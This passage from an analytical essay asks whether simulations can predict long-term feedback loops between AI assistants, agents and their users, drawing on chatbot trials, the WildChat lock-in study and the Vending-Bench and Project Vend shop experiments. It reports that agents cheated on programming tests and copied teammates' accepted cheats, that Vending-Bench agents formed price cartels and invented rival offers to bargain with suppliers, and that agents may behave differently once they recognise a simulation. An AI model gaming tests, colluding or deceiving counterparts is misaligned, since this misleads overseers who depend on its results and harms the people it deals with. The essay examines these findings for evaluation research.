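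This convergence is weaker evidence than the proof. One language model played every part, so its biases may have pulled the group in a particular direction. A run in which the authority ignored the group would separate the effect of those biases from the effect of the loop. The simulated people also received none of the new evidence about the world that would correct a mistake in the mathematical model.

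Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in using WildChat, the public set of conversations that Sheahan and Carroll later replayed. They measured how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three model updates for which they had data, but over the whole period variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

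They describe this as early-stage evidence, and it tests only part of the loop. A break in the trend on the day of an update suggests that the new version affected what people wrote, but it doesn't show that this happened because the new version had learned from earlier users.

### Month-long trials as a target

Experiments on real people offer better data on the human side of these loops. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and personal for some participants and cold and formal for others.

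In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood over time. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

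A simulator with a single latent state called satisfaction, like the one in the chocolate-and-kale model, can't reproduce this, because it would make users less attached as they enjoyed the chatbot less. The simulated user needs at least two states, one for liking the conversations and one for wanting them to continue, and the two must be able to move in opposite directions.

Even a simulator that matched the four weeks could go wrong soon afterwards. The warm versions' engagement advantage fell from 11 points at the start to 4 at session 20, which fits either a straight-line decline or a decline by the same percentage each session. By session 60, a straight-line decline would put the warm versions more than 10 points behind the cold ones, while a constant percentage decline would leave them about half a point ahead.

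In a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end than those who spent less, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so simulators should not model the extra time as the cause. Average daily use barely changed over the month, so a simulator that predicts rapidly growing use under the same instructions would be wrong.

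The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes among participants may be due to the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes such a group.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The study was observational, and only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the later survey. About a quarter of those who answered (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether. A year-long simulation would miss this behavior if its users couldn't quit.

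### Agents that copy each other

An agent can drift without retraining if its inputs include other agents' work. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that outputs the expected answer, and the instructions forbade this. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

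Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

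The cheating spread quickly but became lasting drift only where the agents' memory preserved it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the next problem.

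These agents were commercial models, so the study avoids the problem of overly cooperative simulated users. Its tasks were still artificial, and the network result comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, saw similar escalation in real use (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Agents that exchanged messages over long periods used increasingly grandiose language. During a delay over refunds, one that acted as chief executive filled its notes with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. But the agents kept to the chain of command for months, and none acted on this language by trying to seize power.

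### The simulated vending machine and the real one

Andon Labs has also published the clearest comparison of a simulated agent business with a real one. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. It sees only its most recent history, so it depends on its notes for the rest.

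The simulation models customers with an equation that uses each product's reference price, normal sales and sensitivity to price. If a drink normally sells eight cans a day at $2 and each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2%, the machine will sell four a day at $2.50. The program then adjusts this figure for the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. The agents' behaviour also drifted during the long runs. All the models the researchers examined most closely used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, and on average every model eventually stopped selling. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived. That belief stayed in its history and shaped each later step, as it failed to restock, declared the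 business closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the real test, which put the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Employees persuaded the model to give them discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone pointed out that nearly all the customers were employees, it announced that it would end the employee discount, but it brought discounts back within days.

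In an interview for PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said that the agent's results differed between the simulation and the real shop mainly because real customers could talk to it. The article says that AI bots played the simulated customers, but they were modelled by an equation and couldn't ask for discounts. Running the simulation for more years therefore couldn't have revealed how the agent would fail when customers did.

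The real customers also changed. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which helped, though many had moved on to other tricks. Comparing profits before and after would have attributed some of the effect of this customer drift to the software. In this phase, Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until stronger instructions stopped them.

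Simulators have since improved by including problems seen in deployments. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor as covering a full simulated year and adding problems such as dishonest suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated supermarkets and online shops. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs has moved on to real stores and cafés. But this approach can add only problems that someone has already encountered.

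In a conference talk, also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described a way to combine the two methods. Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's whole history, and continues the copy in simulation. A real AI-run radio station had played a song associated with Nazi marches when a listener asked for it. The company repeated the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A model that never played it in 25 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 11%.

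Starting from a real history also made the agents less likely to notice they were in a simulation, at least for the first few turns. After that, the listeners and customers are artificial again, so the method is better for testing a single decision than six months of change.

### From a recommender to a general assistant

Most of the evidence on closed-loop simulation comes from recommenders, which are easier to simulate than assistants in several ways.

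| | Recommender | General-purpose assistant or agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Choose items from a catalogue | Write anything, and act through tools |
| What the developer tracks | A few logged outcomes, such as clicks and viewing time | Ratings and usage, with no agreed list of other effects |
| What people use it for | Much the same thing from year to year | New tasks that appear after release |
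| Who sets it up | Usually one company | Many businesses, with their own instructions and tools |

Open-ended actions make the transition model harder to write. In the simplest RecSim environment, a video affects the viewer almost entirely through its topic. An assistant's reply about a headache could affect the user through its accuracy, warmth, length or advice to see a doctor, and the simulator's designer has to decide which of these will matter after 100 conversations. A language model playing the user can respond to all of them, but nobody has measured whether it changes as quickly as a person would.

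New uses are a problem for any simulator built from past records. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A simulator fitted to the previous year's conversations would have included too few of these requests. The changes in requests between releases that affected OpenAI's replay forecasts are a short-term version of this problem.

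Vaid's experiments show how much the set-up can matter. One sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat while working alone. When he removed that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with no earlier work to copy. Businesses that build on a general model write their own instructions, and the model's developer can't simulate every set-up. If 1,000 businesses use a model and ten of their set-ups create a harmful loop, a tester who simulates 20 set-ups at random has an 82% chance of missing all ten.

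The lack of an agreed list of effects is a problem even when the task has an obvious score. Vending-Bench ranks agents by how much money they have at the end, so profits counted as success even when some agents earned them by forming price cartels and inventing rival offers to bargain with suppliers. Petersson says his team became more interested in how the agents earned their money after seeing these tactics.

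Feedback loops can also affect recommenders and assistants differently. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders adapt to each user separately, while developers mostly train an assistant to suit all its users together. A recommender may therefore push groups apart while an assistant pulls everyone towards the same view. The mathematics used for recommenders, such as the condition for errors to fade, also applies to assistants, but particular findings about narrowing or homogenisation do not carry over.

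A developer could simulate an agent with a narrow job much as they would a recommender. An agent that only approves or refuses refunds, for example, has few possible actions and measurable outcomes. Such an agent can still create the evidence that seems to support its decisions, as a patrol does. In Petersson's account, an AI agent running a café defended its opening hours by noting that there had been no sales outside them, even though the café was closed then.

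### Mechanisms and comparisons without a forecast

Defenders of simulation can reply that a developer doesn't always need a rate. It may be enough to learn that a harmful mechanism exists, or that one design is safer than another.

The reply is largely right about mechanisms. Training on simulated approval revealed a danger that OpenAI's release tests missed a few months later. Simulations with language models can also reveal mechanisms that nobody wrote into them, which equation-based simulators rarely do. For example, agents colluded in Vending-Bench, although Andon Labs hadn't designed it to test for collusion or told them to collude. Finding no harmful mechanism in a simulation is much less informative. Vending-Bench's customers couldn't ask for discounts, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently with real customers.

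Comparisons between designs are less dependable. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to change users by rotating copies of their program among separate environments, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in their small tests but not in the news recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues got similarly mixed results from filtering the training data, which reduced harm in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in another. If the ranking of two designs changes from one simulation to the next, a developer has little reason to expect it to hold in deployment.

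A ranking is more credible if it stays the same when the tester varies everything they are unsure about. In the message example, keeping old training data beats replacing it whatever the sample size or the spread of message lengths. Vaid's comparison of silent and warning agents is promising but needs repeating with other models and kinds of work.

For other choices, the ranking depends on the missing rate. A developer choosing between a warm assistant and a formal one for long-term use has four weeks of evidence from Kirk and colleagues that the warm one is more engaging. Whether it will still be more engaging after twelve weeks depends on how quickly the advantage fades, and a simulator can't predict that unless somebody first measures the rate.
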